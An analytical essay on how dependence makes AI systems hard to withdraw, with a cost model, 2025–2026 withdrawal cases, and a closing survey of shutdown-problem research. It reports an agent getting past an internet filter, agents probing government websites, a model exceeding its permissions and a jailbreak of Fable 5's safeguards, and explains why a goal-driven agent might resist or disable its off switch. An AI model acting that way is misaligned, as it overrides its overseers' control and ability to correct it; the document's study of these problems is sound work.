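After four years of savings, many people will also have a reason to defend the agent. The integrator earns fees from it, the company's shareholders receive higher dividends, and households may pay slightly lower bills. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that groups with an interest in keeping a technology build up around it and obstruct later attempts to control it. These groups have an advantage in the argument because a technology's benefits tend to be concrete and immediate, whereas its harms tend to be "unanticipated, diffuse, delayed, and collective". An engineer who is worried about the agent has to describe a blackout that hasn't happened to a board that has seen last year's savings.

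Kulveit and colleagues note that AI companies have an incentive to oppose some regulation to protect their future profits. They compare this with the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes. The comparison fits firms that hide evidence of harm, but people who depend on a system can oppose its withdrawal in good faith. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, one of the usual arguments against regulation is that no acceptable alternative exists. This claim is often exaggerated in a technology's first year but may be true by the fourth, partly because of decisions made by the same people who argue it.

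Some of the resistance may be emotional rather than financial. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a growing number of people describe advanced models as close friends, and companies sell AI systems as romantic partners. If a developer withdraws such a system, its users lose something they consider irreplaceable, even if a rival offers a better one at the same price.

### Collingridge's dilemma

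David Collingridge, a researcher on science and technology policy, described this as a general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People could easily change a technology early in its life, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). For the network company, this means the easiest time to reject the agent is before it has made any serious mistakes.

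The dilemma can sometimes be avoided. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of experience and identifies three broad types of risk that societies have managed fairly well. The first type comes from new technologies that cause harm through mechanisms scientists already understand. For example, a new engine's exhaust contains known pollutants, so regulators can work out early what to limit. They still tend to act late, as they did with cars, but they catch up. The second type includes the risks of nuclear power and civil aviation, which were harder to predict. However, a fairly small number of competent organisations ran the facilities or used standard designs, so they could build in several layers of protection from the start. The third type comes from scientific research itself, where control has tended to work better than it has for technology that people deployed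 later.

According to the article, control is harder when the harm occurs through a newly discovered mechanism, when it depends heavily on how people respond to the technology, or when the technology is "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined". A general-purpose AI model seems to have at least the last two of these problems. The maintenance agent is a milder case, because grid engineers already know its possible harms, such as overloaded lines, and a single regulated company runs it. That company therefore has a better chance of escaping the dilemma than a government trying to control an assistant that millions of people use for purposes as different as homework and medical advice.

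Collingridge thought societies should still try to keep control. Genus and Stirling list several approaches he recommended, such as keeping options open and preferring many small units to a few very large ones.

### A simple model of withdrawal cost

An invented calculation illustrates how dependence changes the decision to stop. Let L be the company's daily loss without the agent, after its fallback has done what it can. Let T be the number of days until a full substitute works, and let S be the one-off costs, such as retraining staff and rewriting software. The withdrawal cost is then

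C = L × T + S.

Suppose the agent has developed a fault that might cause a blackout costing H, which is 100 million dollars here, and stopping the agent would prevent it. If the probability of the blackout is p, the expected harm of leaving the agent running is p × H. Stopping it is therefore worthwhile if p × H is greater than C, the cost of stopping, which means that p must be greater than C/H.

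| | Year one | Year four |
|---|---|---|
| L, loss per day | $0.2 million | $3 million |
| T, days until a substitute works | 5 | 20 |
| S, one-off cost | $1 million | $10 million |
| C, withdrawal cost | $2 million | $70 million |
| C/H, probability of harm that justifies stopping | 2% | 70% |

In year one, the company still has its planners and the old program still works, so it should stop the agent if the chance of a blackout is above 2 per cent. In year four, it should stop the agent only if the chance is above 70 per cent. A fault that engineers estimate has a 10 per cent chance of causing a blackout would therefore justify stopping the agent in year one but not in year four.

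The mechanisms of dependence also make each other worse. If only the daily loss had risen to its year-four level, C would be 16 million dollars. If only T had risen, C would be 5 million, and if only S had risen, it would be 11 million. With all three at their year-four levels, C is 70 million, mainly because a slow replacement costs far more when every day without the agent is expensive. Shortening the replacement time therefore saves much more in year four than in year one.

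Among other simplifications, the model keeps H fixed, but a system that people depend on more can usually also do more damage. Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic pressure to use advanced AI in higher-stakes work, with wider permissions. If the agent controlled ten times as much of the network in year four and the blackout would cost a billion dollars, the threshold would fall from 70 to 7 per cent. Greater dependence raises the cost of leaving the system running as well as the cost of stopping it, so it does not always make stopping a worse choice.

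The decision to stop the agent also depends on who pays. The company would bear most of the cost of a withdrawal, while households and hospitals would bear much of the cost of a blackout. If the company expected to pay only half of the 100 million dollars, its threshold in year four would be 140 per cent, so it would never stop the agent for financial reasons, even if it knew a blackout was coming. A regulator that counted everyone's losses would order a stop once the probability of a blackout passed 70 per cent.

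The calculation also assumes that stopping is all or nothing and that each day without the agent costs the same. The company could instead revoke the agent's access to the switches and let it keep booking crews, which might remove most of the danger at a fraction of the cost. The daily loss might also start small and grow as repairs pile up. The result depends on p, which nobody knows precisely. The integrator's engineers may be best placed to estimate it, but their employer loses a customer if the estimate is too high. A regulator might refuse to weigh deaths against lost revenue at all.

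Finally, the model describes a decision on a single day. A company that keeps using the system for another year because stopping is too expensive may find that stopping is even more expensive the next year. Each decision could be correct by this calculation, and the company could still end up in a position it would have paid a lot to avoid.

### Does competition between models solve the problem?

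One reply is that customers can switch suppliers. Several developers sell capable language models that all accept instructions in ordinary English, so an integrator can write software that sends the same request to any of them. On this view, the network company needs a good model but hardly depends on any particular one, and that dependence should decrease further as the models become more alike.

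Easier switching between AI models would make a shutdown less costly. In the model, if the company could move its agent to another developer's language model in two days for a one-off cost of 2 million dollars, the withdrawal cost in year four would fall from 70 to 8 million dollars, and the threshold for stopping would fall to 8 per cent. Language models also seem less prone to lock-in than railway gauges, since two companies can work together while using different models.

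Farrell and Klemperer support part of the reply. When suppliers know that customers will be hard to win back, they compete for them beforehand with introductory offers and price wars, and this can be fiercer than ordinary competition. But it mostly helps customers when they sign up. A low price in year one does not give the network company a working substitute in year four, and it may make one harder to find by encouraging the company to use the agent for more of its work.

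Much of the company's dependence is also on the product around the model, including the agent's permissions, its records of past faults and the programs that read its schedule. A new model may behave differently with the same instructions, so the company has to test it before letting it operate a switch. The number of models a company uses is a poor measure of how easily it could replace one, because it may use one for writing software and another for answering customers, with neither ready to do the other's job. A better test would be to move a working system to another model and measure how long it takes.

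Competition between AI developers helps least when several developers' models share the same problem. Suppose investigators find that all current models misread a certain kind of sensor data during storms. The network company would then have to manage without any AI agent until somebody fixed the problem. It would need people who can plan outages, but competition gives it no reason to keep them.

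### Losing influence without any resistance

Dependence could also build up across a whole country. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system plotted against them or resisted an order. In their account, these institutions serve people as well as they do because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because the institutions need people's work. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to educate its workers, and one that relies on human soldiers faces the risk that they may refuse to fire on a crowd.

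If AI systems do most of the work, institutions lose this second reason to look after people. People would also have less deliberate influence, because strikes achieve little when employers can replace the strikers, and consumers without wages have less to spend. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour has received around 60 per cent of US national income for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy. They compare a future government funded by AI profits with today's "rentier states", which are funded largely by revenue such as oil money and have less need to listen to their citizens.

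Competition can produce this outcome even if nobody wants it. A company that keeps close human oversight of its AI may lose business to one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human officials may fall behind its rivals. Fixing the problem in one place can also move it elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, it would prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend for income on a state that no longer needed them.

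An off-switch would offer little protection in such a society, even if every AI system obeyed it. A government that switched the systems off would lose most of its tax revenue and perhaps the ability to run its courts or pay pensions. In the simple model, L would be enormous and T might be decades, because the country would have to train people for jobs that nobody had done for a generation.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only the feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out the people who would notice what was happening and fight it. New technologies have always met with opposition and regulation, and societies have sometimes changed direction abruptly. Jedlička uses the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Jedlička still counts lock-in and emotional attachment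 among the forces that will shape the future of AI, so the disagreement is mostly about whether people will react in time.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They argue that the pressures spill over from one institution to another, since companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence both politicians and public opinion. This shows how opposition could fail, but not that it would. Jedlička is right that the scenario needs a better account of conflict. But opposition works better while people still have something to withhold. A strike by the network company's planners would be a serious threat in the agent's first year, but by the fourth year it would hardly be noticed.

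But serious conflict may well come early. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that expectations about advanced AI could cause before the technology arrives. Planners who expect the agent to replace them have good reason to strike in its first year, while the company still needs them.

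## What happened when AI systems were withdrawn from use?

In 2026 the US Department of Defense took just over seven months to stop using Claude, even though it had chosen to stop and Anthropic had offered to help. The same year, Anthropic took about three and a half hours to cut off every customer from two of its newest models. Dependence is the obvious explanation for the difference, but the department was also fighting a war and a lawsuit during those months, and some of its staff hoped the order would be reversed.

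### The dispute over military use

Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first AI company to put its most advanced models on the US government's classified networks, according to Harris and Cho's brief for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other AI companies. CBS News' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI technology* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic's Claude was still the only model on the Pentagon's classified networks, where it ran through a partnership with the data company Palantir.

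Anthropic later told a court that the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a policy written for government customers, and in September 2025 demanded it for "all lawful uses" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human making the final decision.

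Anthropic argued that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger soldiers and civilians. It called mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. Pentagon officials replied that such surveillance is already illegal, that the military follows the law, and that they were asking only for lawful uses. They also argued that the armed forces cannot rely on a contractor that believes it has a say in government policy.

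Both sides were probably partly right. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide what its armed forces do. But Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was largely about reliability, and a developer tends to know more than its customers about how its model fails. Wang proposes that developers judge whether a model is fit for release and deployers decide on specific actions. This doesn't settle the case, because the two sides disagreed about whether the model was fit for a whole category of actions.

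The talks ended in the last week of February 2026. CBS News' *Pentagon officials sent Anthropic best and final offer for military use* reports that the Pentagon sent the offer on Wednesday night, with a deadline of Friday evening. Anthropic said the new wording would let the government disregard the two safeguards at will. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the offer on Thursday but promised to help the Pentagon move to another supplier without disrupting military operations.

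### The order of February 27

On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies from hostile countries. He wrote in the same post that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months. Trump threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during that time. The government would have had little reason to make this threat if the Pentagon could have stopped using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, immediately.

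ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* reports that officials already expected the removal to be complicated because staff used Claude in sensitive planning and operations. In March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed a memo that allowed exemptions beyond the six-month phase-out for critical activities "where no viable alternative exists". According to Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon*, units that wanted an exemption had to submit a plan for reducing the risk, and units were to remove Claude first from the most sensitive systems, such as those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Contractors had 180 days to certify that they had complied. One government-contracts lawyer thought most would struggle to do so because they could not easily tell whether a component deep in their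 software came from Anthropic.

### What the Pentagon had built on Claude

The largest known system was Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which Palantir runs. Analysts used it to search satellite images and drone footage, then passed the data to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Reuters reported in March, in an article carried by Air Force Times, that Maven contained many prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Palantir would therefore have to rebuild parts of its software as well as replace the model.

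Staff had also built their own agents to sift through large amounts of data, and would lose them in the move. Some went back to searching the data by hand in Microsoft Excel, which was much slower.

A replacement also needed approval before it could run on military or classified networks. Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a new system in place of an old one could take 12 to 18 months. By that estimate, the work would have lasted until at least February 2027. The Pentagon finished much sooner. By May 1 it had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. Either Saunders was too pessimistic or the department found ways to shorten the procedure he described.

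Not everyone hurried to replace Claude. One official told Reuters that people complied because nobody wanted to end their career over it, but a Pentagon technologist said that some colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of another federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors also had to choose between committing to a new supplier and removing Claude in a way that made it easy to bring back.

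### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. On August 27 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down the first, calling it "unlawful retaliation" for Anthropic's views (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one.

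Both rulings can stand because the laws define the risk differently. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers "any person" who might manipulate a system. The Washington court therefore did not have to find that Anthropic meant harm. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

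Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court's majority accepted two pieces of evidence that Claude might fail the military. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military's version of Claude once it was running. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could, in theory, send updates to it.

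Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail (quoted in Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The fear is reasonable, and the electricity company would have the same fear about a developer that might retire its model. But a sudden stop is disastrous only when nothing is ready to take over. Two weeks before the ruling, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, had said that relying on a single model was a mistake, regardless of any dispute with Anthropic.

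On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the case, and on November 18 the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argues that a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. While the request is pending, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and contracts.

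### Why the removal was late

On September 10, two weeks after the six months ran out, Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the move was complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that all the Maven work had moved "months ago".

The Pentagon told the BBC on Monday, October 5, that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", and gave MeriTalk the same statement. The BBC had asked because several people familiar with the matter said the department was still using Claude the week before, for intelligence and in operations against Iran. Sources in the BBC's report, which MyJoyOnline republished, also described Claude as part of Maven and said staff used it throughout the dispute. Their accounts are hard to reconcile with Michael's. He had a reason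 to present the move as a success, while the BBC's sources were mostly anonymous and may each have seen only part of the department.

The removal took 220 days from the order to the statement, 39 more than the original six months. The Pentagon gave no official reason for the delay. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that Claude's deep integration into Maven would have made it difficult to remove quickly. That probably largely explains why the department needed months. If Michael is right, that explanation is less convincing for the last five weeks, because Maven would have been one of the earlier systems to move.

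The war with Iran began on February 28, the day after the order. It increased the daily loss from going without Claude, as defined in the previous section's withdrawal-cost model. To that extent, the war made the existing dependence worse and was not a separate cause. But it may also have kept technical staff too busy to replace any software, even software that nobody urgently needed.

Hopes that Anthropic would be reinstated could have caused delay even where a good substitute was available, and there were some grounds for those hopes. On September 3 a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklist after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, described the administration as not entirely aligned on the company. Trump then met Amodei twice in the week before the Pentagon's statement.

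The lawsuits probably affected contractors more than the Pentagon. Judge Lin ruled on the day the six months ended, which gave contractors who had waited until then a new reason to keep waiting. The Pentagon, however, could choose a different supplier without winning in court. It may also have given itself more time, since Mondaq refers to a September 30 deadline for ending all activities that involve Anthropic. If that was the deadline, the Pentagon was at most five days late.

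Dependence therefore seems to explain much of the seven months, but any mixture of these causes could explain the last five weeks. Knowing when each system switched, and what reasons units gave for requesting exemptions, would make it easier to tell.

Nobody seems to have published what the removal cost the Pentagon, but Anthropic puts its own losses from the designation at billions of dollars. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. In March, a contractor had complained to Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both accounts could be right, because the models changed a good deal in six months.

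### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the researchers' report of these findings as the reason for the withdrawal that followed.

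At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a government directive under export-control law that barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. With the identity checks that Chan and colleagues describe, Anthropic might have kept serving Americans, but it would have had to collect proof of nationality from a very large number of people who had done nothing wrong.

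Anthropic complied but objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that weaker models on the market could find the same vulnerabilities. Most public information about the case comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the problem look small. However, Anthropic says that government researchers who tested the safeguards before and after the repair agreed that they were extremely strong.

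Anthropic posted a notice that it had suspended both models at 8:50 p.m. Eastern, about three and a half hours after the directive arrived, according to the copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). It could act this quickly because it controlled the service, so nobody had to find copies of the weights or visit a customer's building. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) records that Anthropic asked Amazon to revoke access in every region for customers who reached the models through Amazon's cloud.

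The withdrawal was also easier for customers because the models were new and substitutes were available. Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, so few could have dismissed staff or cancelled other software because of it. Most of the tools they had used the week before still existed. Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8, also remained available through the same accounts.

Some products handled the loss of Fable 5 better than others. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, disabled the model by 11:04 p.m. Eastern and switched its customers' custom agents to Opus 4.8, according to Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026). At Netlify, a web-hosting company that also passes requests on to AI models, requests for Fable 5 failed, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026). An automatic switch is not always better, because a customer may have tested its software with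 only one model. But a customer who prefers an error message needs another plan for getting the work done.

National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned about software that automatically adopts the newest model. A company using such software could have come to rely on Fable 5 within three days without anyone deciding to. It is unclear how many companies were in this position, and there appears to be no published measurement of what customers lost.

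Restoring the models took much longer than stopping them. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, and says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also caused more false alarms during ordinary programming. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, nearly 19 days after the suspension began.

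### GPT-4o and its users

OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 shows that people can object to losing a model even when its owner offers them a newer one. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for almost 15 months when OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7 and removed the older model from the menu the same day. Users protested at once. Some had built work routines around GPT-4o, and others missed its warm manner and wrote as though they had lost a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to return it to paying customers, and it was back within days. He later said it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on in their work.

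OpenAI had the right and the means to withdraw GPT-4o, and did so without technical trouble. It restored the model because of the reaction to the withdrawal. It could do this quickly because it still had the weights and was still serving the model to software developers.

OpenAI's second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o succeeded. On January 29, 2026, it announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on February 13, and it kept to that plan despite further protests. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates how attached users were to the model, since after August 2025 only paying customers could use it, and they had to select it manually. ChatGPT also had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1 per cent would be hundreds of thousands of people. But most users had switched to other models in the six months between the two attempts, which made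 it easier for OpenAI to ignore the rest.

### An afternoon of failing requests

Outages show what happens when a system stops without anyone deciding to stop it. On June 5, 2026, several Claude models began returning more errors than usual at 15:08 UTC. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption* cites Anthropic's status page, which lists Opus 4.6 as recovering after 17 minutes, Sonnet 4.6 after an hour and a quarter, and Opus 4.5 after 2 hours and 21 minutes. Anthropic confirmed that everything was working again at 18:27, 3 hours and 19 minutes after the errors began.

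A customer who could switch to any Claude model might have had a much shorter disruption than one whose software accepted only Opus 4.5. The length of a disruption does not measure the damage, because some requests may still have succeeded, and three hours matter far more to a control room than to someone drafting a letter.

Another outage, on June 23, affected multiple Claude models, Anthropic's website, its programming tool and the connection that other companies' software uses to reach the models. The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) reports that Anthropic began investigating at 14:19 UTC and had found the cause by 14:25. Fable 5 was still suspended at the time, so customers who had replaced it with an older Claude model could have lost their replacement too. A second model from the same developer can stand in for one that is withdrawn, but it may also fail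 if a system they share breaks down.

### Stopping before release

In September 2026 OpenAI paused some of its own work on its most capable models. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traces the decision to September 20, when an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run, then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of these models with tools, and other use of them with tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026), instead links the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

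OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision may have been expensive for OpenAI, which lost sales and time to its competitors. But no outside customer had yet replaced staff or rebuilt software around GPT-6.1 Astra, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was already on sale. Collingridge thought a technology was easiest to change at this early stage, and OpenAI also had some evidence of a problem. Internal tests can provide such evidence before release, but they miss faults that appear only in a customer's systems.

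### Comparing the cases

| Case | Time in use | Depth of integration | Notice | Fallback | Time to removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | One to two years, depending on the account | Deep: classified networks, Maven, staff's own agents | Six months | Other developers' models after approval; Excel for some tasks | About 220 days |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Three days | Probably shallow for most customers | None | Older Claude models | About 3.5 hours |
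| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | 15 months | Personal attachment and some work routines | None | GPT-5 | Same day, then reversed within days |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | 21 months | The same, for far fewer people | 15 days | Newer models | On the announced day |
| Claude outage, June 5, 2026 | Varied by model | Varied by customer | None | Claude models that recovered sooner; other developers' models | Immediate; service back within 3 hours 19 minutes |
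| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Never released | None outside OpenAI | Not needed | GPT-6 Astra | Before release |

The first two rows fit the idea that a system takes longer to remove as people build more on it. GPT-4o fits less well, because OpenAI removed it in a day after 15 months of use. OpenAI could probably act that quickly because most of the loss fell on its users, whom it could leave to cope, at least until they complained. The Pentagon, by contrast, would itself have suffered if Claude had disappeared before a replacement worked. The time a removal takes is therefore a poor measure of dependence unless one also knows who bears the loss.

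The cases differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of integration. One involved a war, another an emergency order, and a third a product that some people loved. They are also among the best-known withdrawals because people disputed them, while a company that quietly replaces its model rarely makes the news. These few cases therefore cannot show how long a typical withdrawal takes or how much it costs.

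These cases show that a widely available commercial model can be switched off, since Anthropic did it in an evening. They also show that a deeply integrated system can be removed, since the Pentagon says it has finished doing so. However, none of them involved an order to stop a deeply integrated system the same day, with no adequate substitute ready. Trump's order of February 27 came close, but he gave the Pentagon six months.

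## Would an AI system allow itself to be switched off?

When withdrawals in 2025 and 2026 took a long time, the causes were approvals, software that had to be rebuilt, and people who wanted the model to stay, rather than resistance from the model. Stuart Russell's answer to the plug argument concerned a more capable machine that could foresee being switched off and act to prevent it. Researchers have tried to work out when a machine would have reason to do that and how to design one that wouldn't. Most of this work is mathematical and deals with imagined agents.

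### Why a goal can be a reason to avoid shutdown

Suppose the electricity company's maintenance agent has the goal of completing as many repairs as possible this year, and it learns that the engineers plan to shut it down in June. It will complete more repairs if they don't, so staying on is useful for its goal even if it has no fear of death. Russell summarizes this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and the same reasoning applies to almost any other goal.

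The argument only applies to a system that can anticipate its shutdown and act to prevent it. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* gives the counterexample of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which doesn't know that people could turn it off and has no means of stopping them. An advanced agent with internet access might disable its off switch, make promises or threats, or copy itself to another server. Words such as "know" and "want" need not imply a mind here, since, as Thornley notes, they can simply mean that the agent acts as if it knew or wanted something.

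Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have several goals, and staying on can serve one while harming another. If the agent also gives weight to what the engineers want, their wish to stop it is a reason for it to stop. Thorstad is concerned with arguments that AI could cause human extinction, which would have to show that an agent would resist shutdown even when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe. That requires strong assumptions about how little the agent cares for people. The criticism is fair, but it is less reassuring about ordinary failures, because an agent might care enough about people's wishes to avoid killing everyone but not enough to abandon a half-finished repair.

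Researchers have also tested how language models respond to shutdown instructions, but they disagree about whether the results show something like a drive to survive or only confusion about the instructions.

### What a corrigible system would do

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Such a system tolerates or assists their attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the system repairs it or at least tells somebody. When it changes itself or builds other systems, it preserves its makers' ability to correct it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares a system without these qualities to an employee crafty enough to defeat every attempt to fire them, perhaps through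 legal technicalities.

Soares and colleagues then examined the simplest case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent maximises a utility function, which is a rule that gives each outcome a score. They wanted a function with five properties:

1. The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause others to.
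4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The third property matters because an agent that had an incentive to shut down, but couldn't reach the button, might do something harmful so that people would press it.

An obvious approach is to reward the agent for shutting down. As an invented example, suppose that continuing to run is worth 10 to the agent and that somebody has a 50 per cent chance of pressing the shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, or give up 1 to guarantee either that somebody presses it or that nobody does.

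| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make sure nobody presses it | Make sure somebody presses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | **9** | 3 |
| 10 | **10** | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | **19** |

An AI agent that gets a reward for being switched off will leave its off button alone only if that reward is close to what it expects from carrying on. That expectation changes all the time, so a reward that is right at first may later be wrong.

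Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the paper, had proposed a technique called utility indifference that keeps adjusting the reward. For each action *a*, the version Soares and colleagues tested adds this amount to the agent's score for a shutdown:

f(a) = E[normal score | button not pressed, a] − E[shutdown score | button pressed, a]

E is the expected value, an average weighted by probability. The agent now expects the same total whether or not anybody presses the button, so it won't give up anything to influence that choice.

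Unfortunately, the agent also has no incentive to keep the shutdown button useful. If it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines obey the button takes slightly more work, it will skip that work because the adjustment compensates it for any score it loses if the machines fail to stop. *Human Control* (2023) helps describe this problem by distinguishing an agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, which is complete only when any agents it has created have stopped too.

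The other flaw is that the agent could cause its own shutdown after any piece of bad news. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss has an expected score of 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The formula gives the agent the score it would expect if nobody had pressed the button, and with the arm in place, an unpressed button means the coin landed heads. The agent therefore values the arm at 10 and builds it, although the arm doesn't affect the coin.

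Soares and colleagues did not find a function with all five properties. They also advised against adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because the agent would still have a reason to look for deceptions the penalties missed. They compared adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

### The off-switch game

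Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, proposed to make the machine unsure about what people want, so that it treats their decision to stop it as useful information. In their game, a robot is considering an action that has value U to a human. The robot tries to do what is best for her but does not know U, whereas she does. The robot moves first and has three options:

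- It can act immediately, without giving her a chance to stop it, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can defer, which means that it proposes the action and waits. This yields U if she allows the action and 0 if she switches the robot off.

A human who always chooses correctly allows the action only if it does not harm her. Deferring to her is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], while the robot can get at most max(E[U], 0) without her. Deferring is never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

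Suppose a robot is considering an action worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately gives 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring to a human who blocks the action when it would be harmful gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Her decision is therefore worth 4 to the robot, which would lose that advantage by disabling the switch. The advantage depends on her knowing whether the action is harmful. If lightning stopped the robot 40 per cent of the time, whether or not the action was good, waiting to see if it struck would be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, less than acting immediately.

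The result changes if the human makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, so it beats acting only while *e* is below 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a lone toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

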